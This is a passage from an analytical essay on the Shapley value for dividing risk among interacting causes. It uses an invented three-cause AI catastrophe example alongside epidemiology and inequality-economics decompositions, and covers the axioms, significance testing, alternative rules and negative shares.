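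An average can hide large differences between orders. Kargin proposes measuring these differences by the variance of a player's contribution across orders, which he calls the Shapley uncertainty. The idea comes from bargaining. In one well-known model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and whoever happens to go first gets the larger piece. Before the bargaining begins, each player's expected share is half of the pie, and the variance measures the risk that the actual share will be larger or smaller.

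Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the shares and is easier to read. In the AI example it separates two causes that have the same average:

| Cause | Lowest share | Highest share | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4 | 18 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Malicious use | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Racing | 0 | 12 | 5 | 5.4 |

Racing's share varies more than that of malicious use because racing depends entirely on other causes. If the causes' effects were additive, every order would give the same shares and the standard deviations would be zero. With only two causes, both have the same standard deviation, which is half the size of their interaction surplus. Reporting the standard deviation beside the average is therefore a good way to show how much of the result depends on dividing interactions.

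Kargin also uses the spread to test for statistical significance. For the heart-attack data, he calculates standard deviations of 0.118 for LDL, 0.110 for smoking, 0.056 for VLDL and 0.057 for HDL. He compares these with the shares and concludes that only LDL and smoking have significant effects at the 5% level. Even if the test is valid, the result for smoking is doubtful, because its share is only 1.92 times its standard deviation on the rounded figures, just below the 1.96 that a two-sided test requires.

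The more serious mistake is to treat the spread across orders as sampling error. Sampling error arises because researchers observe only some patients, and it shrinks as they observe more. The spread across orders would remain even if they observed every patient, because it comes from the interactions. In bargaining, chance picks one order and the players receive the payoffs from that order, but nothing picks an order in which smoking and cholesterol cause a heart attack. In the AI example, all eight values of v(S) are known exactly because they are invented, so there is no statistical uncertainty. Yet each of the three shares is less than 1.96 times its standard deviation, so every cause of the catastrophe would count as insignificant under the test.

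The opposite error is also possible. If two factors have additive effects, each factor's contribution is the same in every order, so the test would find both significant even if the study had only a dozen patients.

A proper test measures how much the average would change with a different sample of people. In their 2016 paper, Ferguson and colleagues did this for the Norwegian study of chronic cough that Eide and Gefeller had used, which covered 4,270 residents of Hordaland county. Smoking had an average attributable fraction of 35.0% (95% confidence interval 25.3% to 44.6%), and occupational dust and gas had 12.5% (7.2% to 17.8%). The standard errors in their 2020 stroke paper are no more than 0.2 percentage points, but these cover only the error from random simulation. Ferguson and colleagues say that confidence intervals would require repeating the whole procedure on resampled data.

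Sampling error can be larger than the shares themselves. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* (2026), a study of 1,306 people with fatty liver disease, divides an estimated effect on liver scarring among five components of metabolic syndrome. High fasting glucose has the largest Shapley value, 0.018, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.013 to 0.049. None of the five values differs significantly from zero, and the study treats the ranking as only descriptive.

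For AI catastrophe, the counterpart of sampling error is doubt about the values of v(S). For example, nobody has observed a world with misalignment and racing but no malicious use. If an analyst lowered the estimated risk in that world from 10 points to 4 and changed nothing else, the total would still be 20, but the shares would become 9 for misalignment, 7 for malicious use and 4 for racing, so malicious use and racing would no longer tie.

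## Do the Shapley axioms fit catastrophe risk?

The usual reason for splitting every interaction surplus equally is Shapley's 1953 theorem that only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies a short list of axioms. Anyone who accepts all the axioms must also accept shares of 10, 5 and 5 points in the three-cause AI example. But Shapley was thinking of players who cooperate for a joint gain, and an axiom that suits them may not suit misaligned systems or competitive pressure.

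### Four axioms and the one rule that satisfies them

Write N for the full set of causes and φⱼ(v) for the share that a rule gives cause j when the risk function is v. The axioms usually take this form:

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the risk that removing all the causes would prevent. | Sum of φⱼ(v) over all j = v(N) − v(none) |
| Symmetry | Two causes that always add the same risk get the same share. | If v(S and i) = v(S and j) for every S without i or j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
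| Null player | A cause that never adds any risk gets nothing. | If v(S and j) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | When one risk function is the sum of two others, each share is also the sum of two shares. | φⱼ(v + w) = φⱼ(v) + φⱼ(w) |

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* follows the 1953 paper and lists only three axioms, because one of them covers both efficiency and null players.

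Only one rule is left because the risk can be broken into its interaction surpluses, and the axioms determine how to divide each one when it is treated as a separate risk function. Misalignment and racing have a surplus of 6 points, which exists only when both are present. Malicious use adds nothing to this surplus, so the null player axiom gives it no share. Misalignment and racing are interchangeable here, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency requires those shares to add up to 6, so each gets 3. The same reasoning settles every other surplus, and additivity requires a cause's total share to be the sum of its shares of the surpluses. This is the equal splitting of surpluses that gave 10, 5 and 5.

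Without additivity, the other axioms don't single out the Shapley value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms but not additivity. It gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among everyone else. In the AI example, each cause would get 6.7 points.

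Neyman (1989) shows in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine the shares even if we apply them only to the game in question, to versions of it with some players left out, and to sums and differences of these. This largely answers the further objection that the way we divide the risk in this world should not depend on how a rule would treat unrelated worlds.

### Monotonicity in place of additivity

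Young (1982) derived the same rule from different axioms in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a cause adds at least as much risk to every set of causes under v as under w, its share must be at least as large under v as under w.

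A cause with identical contributions under v and w must therefore have the same share in both, since neither share may be smaller than the other. If no cause ever adds anything, symmetry and efficiency give every cause zero. A null player makes the same contributions as in that case, so it also gets zero, and the null player axiom doesn't have to be assumed. In the AI example, deleting the 6-point surplus of misalignment and racing doesn't change what malicious use adds to any set, so the share of malicious use cannot change. By repeating such steps, Young shows that every cause must get its Shapley value.

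Strong monotonicity seems a reasonable demand on a measure of risk. If new evidence makes racing look more dangerous in every combination of causes, the points assigned to racing should not fall. But the guarantee does not extend to percentages. If researchers discovered that misaligned systems carry a further 20 points of risk that no other cause affects, racing would keep its 5 points, but its percentage of the total would fall from 25% to 12.5%, even though the evidence about racing had not changed.

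The condition also assumes that a cause's share should depend only on its own contributions. Someone who thinks the larger danger should get more of a joint surplus will reject the condition.

### Shares that add up when the list is incomplete

Any list of the causes of AI catastrophe probably leaves something out, but efficiency still makes the shares of the listed causes add up to the total being divided. Those shares don't limit how much an omitted cause could account for, and assuming they do is a mistake epidemiologists know well. Benichou recounts an estimate that 41% of breast cancers were jointly attributable to four factors, including a late first birth and a family history of the disease. A factor discovered later could still have an attributable fraction above 59%, because a case may need more than one cause and because adding a factor changes the comparison group, whose members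 must now be free of the new factor too.

Suppose that nothing in the AI example could happen without weak computer security at the developers, which the analyst forgot to list. The analyst's three shares already add up to 100%. Adding weak security to the list leaves the total at 20 points but changes the shares:

| Cause | Share without security on the list | Share with security on the list |
|---|---|---|
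| Misalignment | 10 | 6.2 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 3.2 |
| Racing | 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak security | – | 7.2 |

The forgotten cause has the largest share, and its attributable fraction is 100%. Racing and malicious use no longer tie, because racing was only in surpluses that already had two or three members, where adding another member dilutes each share less than in a smaller surplus.

A defender can reply that efficiency requires only that the shares add up to the risk that removing the listed causes would prevent. The list can be incomplete, and any other risk stays outside the division. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same idea for agents who share responsibility for an outcome. In one example the outcome is certain, but the agents could have reduced its probability to 0.2, so the amount to divide among them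 is 0.8. This reply works for unlisted causes that act independently, but not for weak security. Its effect lies entirely within the 20 points, and the axiom assigns that effect to the listed causes.

Some critics would drop efficiency. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect the importance of a model's inputs to be additive when the inputs interact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, point out that efficiency is usually redundant for someone who only wants a ranking. By contrast, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider efficiency the one axiom worth keeping, because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. These views are compatible because dividing a risk requires efficiency by definition, but an analyst who only wants to know which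 danger is greatest doesn't need to divide the risk.

### An attacker and an unguarded model

Suppose an attacker could cause a catastrophe only by stealing a particular AI model, and the model is harmless unless the attacker gets it. Neither the attacker nor the model's poor security creates any risk alone, but together they create 10 points of risk. Symmetry gives each of them 5 points. Most people would hold the attacker more responsible than the poor security, and theories of responsibility support this judgment. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that moral responsibility involves intention and knowledge as well as causation.

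The risk function v contains no information about intention or knowledge. Swapping the attacker and the missing lock in v would leave every value unchanged, so a rule that used only v could favour one of them only by distinguishing them by name. Symmetry is therefore hard to reject as a principle for summarising v. The objection applies to v itself, which leaves out something that matters for blame.

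An analyst can include it by using a weighted Shapley value, which divides each surplus in proportion to weights chosen beforehand. If the attacker has three times the weight of the missing lock, the shares become 7.5 and 2.5 points. A court might justify such weights by the attacker's intent. A forecaster describing where the risk comes from has no comparable basis for weights, because the attacker's intent doesn't change how many points removing either cause would prevent.

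### A cause that waits for another to fail

The null player axiom requires a zero share only for a cause that adds no risk to any combination of the other causes. A cause that adds nothing to the actual risk can therefore still get a share. Suppose that one developer's misaligned system creates 10 points of risk, and that a second developer would release a similar but safer system, with 4 points of risk, only if the first withdrew. With both developers present, the risk is 10 points, so the second adds nothing. But it would add 4 points if the first were absent, so it isn't a null player. Its Shapley value is the average of 0 and 4, or 2 points, and the first developer gets 8.

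Fryer and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, criticise this property of the Shapley value in machine learning, where analysts use it to choose inputs for a model. In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi, and the Shapley value divides the fare into shares of 1, 3 and 6, although the passenger who travels farthest would run up the whole fare alone. If the passengers were model inputs, an analyst looking for the smallest set that produces the full total would choose only the third, even though the other two receive 40% of the credit.

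*A Theory of Attribution* (Feldman 2007) proposes an exclusion axiom for such cases. A factor gets no share if removing it from the full set changes nothing, while removing any other factor does make a difference. Under this rule, the backup developer gets 0 points and the first developer gets 10. This split better describes who is creating risk now. But removing the first developer would prevent only 6 points because the backup would then step in, and the backup's zero share doesn't show this. The axiom also doesn't apply when two factors could each completely replace the other.

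The null player axiom guarantees a zero share only to causes that add nothing according to v, so a badly chosen v can give a share to something with no effect. Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds two inputs and ignores a third. If the third input has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and v measures how well a set of inputs predicts the output, their formula gives the third input 16% of the credit. Someone analyzing AI risk would make the same mistake by defining v as the risk forecasters would estimate after learning that certain things were present. Resignations by safety researchers might then get a share of the risk merely because they are a warning sign. Defining v by what would happen if someone removed the cause avoids this.

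Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. They call an input irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible rule that explains the model's prediction. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they reject the defence that Shapley values measure a different kind of importance, because they cannot see any meaning the values could have that would not mislead people who rely on them. Their examples don't violate the null player axiom, however, since the value function gives the irrelevant inputs some effect. Il Idrissi and colleagues later wrote that no rule for dividing a total can correct a poorly chosen value function.

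### Averaging over rival models

Additivity concerns sums of games, and for risk such sums often mean something. If the first AI catastrophe could come in this decade or the next, its total probability is the sum of the probabilities for the two decades. Additivity ensures that racing's points for the whole period equal its points for the first decade plus its points for the second. The axiom nevertheless has a poor reputation, even among game theorists. Kumar and colleagues consider the sum of two games not especially meaningful, and they quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls additivity "mathematically convenient".

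The axiom is most useful when experts disagree about the risk function. Suppose two models are equally credible. One is the AI example, in which misalignment gets 10 of the 20 points of total risk. In the other, misalignment gets 0.2 of 2 points.

| Model | Total risk | Misalignment's points | Misalignment's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Average of the two models | 11 | 5.1 | 46% |

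An analyst can average the two risk functions and then calculate the Shapley value, or calculate a Shapley value for each function and then average them. Either way, misalignment gets 5.1 of the 11 points, or 46%. Averaging misalignment's percentage shares under the two functions gives 30% instead. Frye and colleagues mention the same advantage in machine learning, where a combined model's Shapley values are weighted sums of its component models' Shapley values.

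The 30% is the expected share that the correct model assigns to misalignment. The 46% gives more weight to the model that predicts more danger. If a catastrophe occurred, someone who had found the two models equally credible should then give the first a probability of 20/22, or 91%, because it had made the catastrophe ten times as likely as the second had. Weighting the models' misalignment shares of 50% and 10% by 91% and 9% gives 46%. This is the appropriate figure for dividing the overall risk, but it lets the most pessimistic model largely determine the shares. If the second model's total were 0.2 points instead of 2, with misalignment still at 10% of it, the pooled share would be almost 50%.

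This works only with ordinary averages. Some forecasters prefer geometric means, which would put the combined total here at about 6.3 points. The Shapley value of a geometrically pooled risk function is generally not the geometric mean of the separate Shapley values.

Li and colleagues object to additivity for a different reason. They judge a ranking of players by adding the players in that order and summing the performance after each addition. They found two value functions for four players where the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each function but the worst possible for their sum. In these functions, adding a player often lowers performance, whereas the causes of a catastrophe mostly increase the risk. But Li and colleagues also prove that, with three or more players, the best ranking can change while every Shapley value stays the same. So although Shapley shares can be averaged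 across models, they don't reliably show the order in which to tackle the causes.

### What other rules would give

Each axiom has critics, and dropping one allows other rules. Proportional rules give up additivity. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule that divides each group's surplus among its members in proportion to what they produce alone. In the paper's example, farmers who own different amounts of land work it together. The rule divides the harvest exactly in proportion to the land each farmer owns, while the ordinary Shapley value has a much less intuitive formula.

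The rule suits AI risk less well. Béal and colleagues define their value only when every player's stand-alone amount is non-zero and all have the same sign, but racing alone produces no risk. Extending the formula to allow zero gives racing nothing and misalignment 15.3 points. If the analyst decided that racing alone carries 1 point of risk and left the other values of v unchanged, racing's share would rise from 0 to 2.7 points, while its ordinary Shapley value would rise only from 5 to 5.3. The proportional shares therefore depend heavily on estimates for worlds with a single danger, and nobody has observed such a world.

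Feldman's proportional marginal attribution instead starts from the full world and measures how much risk removing causes would prevent. It averages over orders of removal, giving more weight to those that begin with causes whose removal prevents little risk. In the AI example, this lowers misalignment's share to 8.5 points and gives racing a slightly larger share than malicious use.

Epidemiologists have also compared the Shapley method, which weights causes equally, with proportional weighting in a hypothetical disease with three exposures. When the exposures interacted in complex ways, the two methods gave them different shares and ranked them differently. The epidemiologists recommended the Shapley method until the proportional method was better understood. That is a sensible way to choose between statistical tools, but it isn't evidence that equal splitting describes the causes more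 accurately.

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. It averages a cause's contributions over all sets of the other causes, weighting each set equally. In the AI example, the shares add up to only 18.5 of the 20 points because each cause gets a quarter of the three-way surplus instead of a third. The sum can also be too large. If any two of three causes would be enough for a catastrophe, each gets 50%, for a total of 150%.

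| Rule | Axiom it gives up | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Equal shares for all but null players | Additivity | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Proportional Shapley value, extended to zero | Additivity | 15.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 20 |
| Proportional marginal attribution | Additivity | 8.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 20 |
| Weighted Shapley value, double weight for malicious use | Symmetry | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 20 |
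| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18.5 |

Li and colleagues also describe a weighted Banzhaf value, in which each of the other causes is present with a probability other than one half. As this probability approaches 1, the shares in the AI example approach 18, 10 and 12 points, the amounts that removing each cause alone would prevent. As it approaches 0, they approach 4, 2 and 0, the risks that the causes produce alone. For AI, the probability could express how likely the other dangers are to persist. This gives it a clearer meaning than the weights in the Shapley formula. However, the shares no longer add up to the total risk.

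### Fairness to players and description of causes

Much of the appeal of the axioms comes from fairness. When people divide a joint profit, efficiency ensures that they distribute all of it, symmetry prevents favouritism, and the null player axiom stops anyone from being paid for contributing nothing. Racing pressure has no interests, so assigning it 5 points of the risk can't be unfair to it. An argument that the shares are fair therefore doesn't show that they describe the risk correctly.

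Fairness does matter if the players are companies or governments, for example when they have to share the cost of insurance against an AI disaster. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) divides a group's blame among its members using the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Young's theorem shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Strong monotonicity seems natural here, since nobody should get less blame for contributing more to the harm in every combination of players.

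Even among agents, the result can seem unfair. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that those who contribute most to a shared task may get the most blame when it goes wrong. A developer that ran every known safety test and one that ran none could have identical effects in v, and symmetry would then make them equally liable. The timing of the judgement matters too. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, distinguish backward-looking responsibility, for an effect that has already occurred, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns an agent's power to affect what might happen. Shares of a future catastrophe's probability are forward-looking, so a court couldn't use them to determine which company caused an actual disaster.

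As a description, the Shapley value is a summary. Il Idrissi and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing how to condense the values of all possible coalitions into one number per player. In the AI example, the Shapley value condenses eight values into three. The same three shares would fit a very different world, in which misalignment always adds 10 points of risk and malicious use and racing always add 5 each. Removing misalignment would prevent 10 points in that world but 18 in the original one. No additive summary fits the original world well. The best fit by least squares uses the Banzhaf shares. It predicts a risk of 15 points with all three causes present, where the true figure is 20, and −3.5 points with none present.

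Kumar and colleagues add that people don't normally explain events by averaging over every possible comparison. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people would explain its long wings by the temperature, because the wings would still have grown long if one mutation had been missing, but not without the right temperature. The Shapley value also gives temperature the largest share, which weakens the criticism, but that share, two thirds, doesn't correspond to anything observable in the beetle.

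Replies to the critics up to 2026 mostly accept this limit. Il Idrissi and colleagues agree that the axioms provide little justification outside game theory, and recommend choosing the value function carefully and then a rule that suits the purpose. Li and colleagues design new rules without additivity or efficiency. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* calculates Shapley shares for eleven barriers facing people affected by automated decisions. No barrier's share is above 11%, and removing any one barrier alone would achieve almost nothing, so the study presents the shares as an allocation under its chosen value function, "not as a causal claim". The same caveat applies to racing's 25% in the AI example, since five other rules applied to the same eight numbers give it anything from nothing to a third of the risk.

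## What inequality economics learned from the same method

Economists who study inequality and poverty have used Shapley shares since the 1990s, and applying them to real data has exposed faults that are easy to miss in an invented example with three causes. Like analysts dividing a risk among its causes, these economists want to know how much each of several factors contributes to an indicator, such as the Gini index of income inequality or the proportion of people in poverty.

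In 1999 the economist Anthony Shorrocks circulated a general method for dividing an economic statistic among the factors that contribute to it, which he published in 2013. A Shorrocks decomposition is the Shapley value with the statistic in place of the risk function v(S), so it requires a value of the statistic for every subset of the factors.

The method is now common in some areas of economics. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, August 2025) lists recent studies that use it to explain wealth gaps between racial groups, the spread of wages and the take-up of disability insurance, but still describes it as underused. The paper is wrong to list as a property that the contributions always add up to the whole value of the function. Any value that remains when all the factors are removed, like the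 last 4% of cases in Begg's example, belongs to none of them.

### Growth, redistribution and a residual

A standard use of the method is to explain a change in poverty. Suppose ten people live in a country with a poverty line of 12. Average income rises from 20 to 30, and the distribution becomes more equal. The table shows the incomes before and after, and what they would have been with each change alone. The numbers are invented.

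| Average income | Distribution | Incomes | People in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4, 6, 6, 10, 10, 18, 24, 30, 36, 56 | 5 |
| New | Old | 6, 9, 9, 15, 15, 27, 36, 45, 54, 84 | 3 |
| Old | New | 6, 10, 10, 10, 16, 18, 24, 30, 32, 44 | 4 |
| New | New | 9, 15, 15, 15, 24, 27, 36, 45, 48, 66 | 1 |

In a simple example, the number of people in poverty falls by four. Growth alone would have lifted two people out of poverty and redistribution alone would have lifted one, which leaves one person unexplained. Gaurav Datt and Martin Ravallion, who proposed this kind of split in 1992, reported the unexplained part as a residual. The residual depends on the reference year. In *Clarifying Poverty Decomposition*, Muller (2008) writes out a version that measures each factor's effect with the other held at its later value. In the example, growth then accounts for three people, redistribution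 for two, and the residual is minus one.

Other economists avoided the residual by fixing the order of the two factors. Muller reports that Jain and Tendulkar used a formula in 1990 that amounts to putting redistribution first and growth second, which would credit redistribution with one person and growth with three. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* puts growth first, which would credit each factor with two. The Shorrocks decomposition averages the two orders, crediting growth with 2.5 people and redistribution with 1.5. It splits the residual in half, because the residual with the old year as reference equals the interaction surplus of the two factors.

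Datt and Ravallion knew that averaging would remove the residual, but they considered it arbitrary. Shorrocks disagreed, because the average follows from a systematic rule that applies to any indicator with any number of factors. He is right that the average isn't an ad hoc fix for poverty statistics. But the rule splits the residual equally because one of its axioms treats the factors alike, not because of any evidence about this country's poverty.

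The residual is also an incomplete description because it is a net figure, like the excess in Begg's example. If the ten people keep their places in the income ranking, two escape poverty only because both changes happen, and one would have escaped through either change alone, so the residual is two minus one, or one.

Practice has moved towards Shorrocks. The software that Azevedo provides for Datt and Ravallion's decomposition now averages over all orders.

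Muller objects to treating a zero residual as the mark of a good method. In his view, splitting a change over time means adding up many tiny changes, each of which belongs clearly to one factor. A residual arises because analysts usually know only the starting and ending values. For example, when a rectangle grows from 2 by 3 to 4 by 6, its area rises by 18. Lengthening each side alone would add 6, and the remaining 6 is a corner that exists only because both sides grew. If both grew steadily over the same period, adding up the tiny changes divides the corner equally between them. If one side finished growing before the other began, the side that grew later gets the whole corner.

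Historical data can help economists decide how to divide a past change among its causes. With yearly data on incomes, they could follow growth and redistribution as they happened instead of averaging over hypothetical orders of events. Someone dividing the rise in AI risk since 2020 might do the same, given estimates for the years in between. Dividing today's total risk is different, because the world never moved along a traceable path from a state with none of the causes to the present one.

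Chantreuil and Trannoy (2013), in *Inequality decomposition values*, defend the Shapley shares in another way. They want each income source's share to equal the effect of removing that source, while all the shares add up to total inequality. This is generally impossible if the effect is on inequality itself. They prove, however, that exactly one other function makes it possible, and that the resulting shares are the Shapley values. Game theorists call this function the potential. For the three AI causes it is a weighted sum of the risks of all the combinations:

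(4 + 2 + 0)/3 + (8 + 10 + 2)/6 + 20/3 = 12.

Removing misalignment lowers the potential by 10, to 2, and this drop of 10 is misalignment's Shapley value. But a policymaker cares about the risk, which removing misalignment would lower by 18 points.

### Setting an income to zero or making it equal

The most serious fault appears before any averaging begins, when the analyst decides what it means to remove an income source. Chantreuil and Trannoy's example has three people with three sources of income:

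| Person | Wages | Capital income | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 1 | 23 |
| 3 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 35 |

They measure inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises towards 1 as income becomes concentrated among fewer people. For three people it equals two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, divided by total income. Here that is (2/3) × 21/72, or 0.194.

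Removing allowances could mean that nobody receives any. It could also mean that everyone receives the average allowance of 2, which removes the inequality in allowances but not the money. Chantreuil and Trannoy define a version of the decomposition for each meaning. Some of the index values they print contain misprints, but the incomes give these:

| Sources left as they are | Gini if the others are zero | Gini if the others are equalised |
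|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.178 | 0.037 |
| Capital income | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Allowances | 0.222 | 0.019 |
| Wages and capital income | 0.202 | 0.185 |
| Wages and allowances | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| Capital income and allowances | 0.199 | 0.157 |
| All three | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Averaging over all orders then produces two very different sets of shares:

| Source | Share of total income | Share of inequality, others set to zero | Share of inequality, others equalised |
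|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 20.8% | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| Capital income | 70.8% | 42.0% | 75.4% |
| Allowances | 8.3% | 34.3% | 6.3% |

Allowances account for a third of inequality if removing a source of income means setting it to zero, and a sixteenth under the other meaning of removal. The larger figure is odd, because abolishing allowances would raise the Gini index from 0.194 to 0.202. In that calculation, adding allowances lowers inequality in every case except the one where nobody has any other income. There it raises the index from 0, the value that Chantreuil and Trannoy assign to a world without income, to 0.222. The Shapley formula gives that case a weight of one third, which is enough to outweigh all the others. Allowances therefore get a large share of actual inequality because they would be unequal if people had no other income.

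Equalising avoids this by keeping total income at 72. Allowances of 2, 1 and 3 make little difference to inequality when everyone also has a large, equal income from other sources. Chantreuil and Trannoy consider this version closer to the spirit of inequality measurement.

The same contrast appears in real data. Sastre and Trannoy (2000), in *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, divided the inequality of British household incomes in 1995 among three sources:

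| Source | Share of total income | Share of inequality, others set to zero | Share of inequality, others equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 71.8% | 24.9% | 83.6% |
| Capital income | 11.4% | 60.9% | 11.8% |
| Transfers | 16.8% | 14.2% | 4.6% |

Removing an income source can mean setting it to zero or giving every household the same amount of it. This choice determines whether capital income or earnings is the main source of British inequality. For the United States in 1994, setting sources to zero gives earnings a share of inequality just below zero, while equalising them gives earnings 81.2%. The first figure would mean that differences in earnings had nothing to do with American inequality. Setting sources to zero probably gives this result because many households have no capital income or no transfers. The calculation includes hypothetical countries where one of these is the only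 source of income, and such countries would be extremely unequal.

Sastre and Trannoy recommend equalising, mainly because its results change less when they regroup the sources. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that equalising answers the right question. A government thinking of abolishing a benefit needs to know what would happen if nobody received it, even if the resulting shares are unstable. Nguyen, who uses Shapley averaging to account for changes in poverty and other indicators, describes the procedure as a statistical exercise that assumes one factor can change while everything else stays constant. Abolishing earnings would change who receives benefits, so neither version describes what a real reform would do.

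### Negative shares

Suppose the government gives each of the three people in Chantreuil and Trannoy's example another 24. Total income doubles while the gap between the richest and poorest stays the same, so the Gini index halves from 0.194 to 0.097. How much of the remaining inequality comes from the payment?

If removing an income means setting it to zero, the payment adds nothing to inequality when it is the only income and lowers inequality by 0.097 when it is added to the others. The average of these two effects is −0.049, so the payment's share of inequality is −50% and the other incomes' share is 150%. If removing an income means equalising it, the payment's share is zero, because everyone already receives the same amount.

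Chantreuil and Trannoy prove that, in general, setting sources to zero gives an equally distributed source a negative share if the inequality index is relative, like the Gini index, which depends on the proportions between incomes. The share is zero if the index is absolute, like the variance, which depends on the differences between incomes. They add that their results also hold for equalising, but Sastre and Trannoy point out that an equally distributed source then gets a share of zero even under a relative index.

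Economists still disagree about whether a flat payment should get a share of zero. A negative share seems reasonable because the payment reduces relative inequality, but one of the axioms that Shorrocks proposed in 1982 requires zero for any equally distributed source. In 2022, Ivica Urban defended an older way of dividing the Gini index, which critics wanted to abandon because it gives such sources zero.

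Negative shares make percentages hard to read, because another source's share can then be 150%, and no source can be responsible for more inequality than exists. Audoly and colleagues warn that contributions may be negative if the function itself can be negative, but they are wrong to say that otherwise each contribution is a proportion of the total. The Gini index is never negative here, yet the flat payment has a negative share. A share can be negative only if adding the factor can lower the indicator. The causes in the AI example never lower the risk, so their shares can't be negative. If an analyst added safety research or government oversight to the list, those shares could well be negative, and the dangers' shares could then add up to more than 100% of the risk.

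### Longer lists and the variance rule

A source's share can also change when the analyst splits or merges the other sources, even though nobody's income changes. In the three-person example, combining capital income and allowances raises the share of wages from 23.7% to 44.6% if we set sources to zero, but only from 18.3% to 19.0% if we equalise them.

Sastre and Trannoy measured the same effect for transfers:

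| Other sources on the list | Britain, set to zero | Britain, equalised | United States, set to zero | United States, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market income as one source | 47.2% | 5.5% | 69.1% | 9.8% |
| Earnings and capital income | 14.2% | 4.6% | 32.2% | 8.8% |
| Wages, self-employment and capital income | −2.5% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Listing market income as three items instead of one is alone enough to change British transfers from causing almost half of inequality to slightly reducing it. Equalising reduces this effect, but the transfers' share still falls by a quarter. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping factors to save computing time, but don't mention that this can change the shares of factors outside the group. The Owen value is a partial solution, because a source's share doesn't change when the analyst divides other groups more or less finely.

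Shorrocks had ruled out this behaviour long before he proposed his general solution. Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, set out principles for dividing inequality among income sources. As Chantreuil and Trannoy summarise them, one is that a source's share must not depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes. Together with the other axioms, including adding up and a zero share for equal sources, it leaves a single rule:

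share of a source = covariance of that source with total income / variance of total income.

The covariance measures how strongly a source tends to be high for people whose total income is high. Splitting or merging the other sources can't affect a source's share, because the formula contains only that source and the total. In the three-person example, the rule gives wages 18.9%, capital income 75.7% and allowances 5.4%, close to the result of equalising.

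Chantreuil and Trannoy prove that the Shapley decomposition gives the same shares as the variance rule when variance is the measure of inequality. The variance of a sum contains a term for each source and each pair of sources, but none for larger combinations, and the Shapley value splits each pair's surplus equally. Up to a constant factor, the variance of total income in the example is 222. Wages alone contribute 8, their surplus with capital income is 64, and their surplus with allowances is 4. Wages therefore get 8 + 32 + 2 = 42, or 18.9%. Merging capital income and allowances into one source doesn't change this, because its surplus with wages is 64 + 4 = 68, and wages get 8 + 34 = 42.

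With the Gini index, as in the AI example, the share given to one item can depend on how the others are grouped. In the AI example, all three causes together have a surplus of 6 points that no pair accounts for. A cause gets a third of that surplus (2 points) when all three are listed separately, and half of it (3 points) when the other two are combined.

The variance rule gives the same shares whichever index measures inequality. Shorrocks saw this as a "particularly attractive feature" for applied research, since economists who disagree about the index could agree about the shares. Chantreuil and Trannoy think the shares should depend on the index, because each index reflects a view about which inequalities matter most. They give the example of ten people with two sources of income, each paying 1,000 in total. Eight people get 1 from each source. The two richest get 100 and 892 from the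 first source, but 484 and 508 from the second. The second source differs from the first only in dividing income more evenly between the two richest people. The variance is more sensitive than the Gini index to differences at the top, so it assigns more of the inequality to the first source. Calculated from these incomes, the first source's share is 58.2% under the variance rule and 52.3% under a standard division of the Gini index. Chantreuil and Trannoy print a slightly higher figure for the variance rule, 59.9%.

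Their objection is convincing if the choice of index reflects a judgement about inequality. Someone who cares mainly about the poor has little use for shares that depend on squared differences between the rich. In any case, the rule has no direct counterpart for catastrophe risk. It requires sources that add up to each person's total income, but the causes of a catastrophe do not simply add up. There is also no population of worlds in which to measure a covariance.

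### From incomes to probabilities

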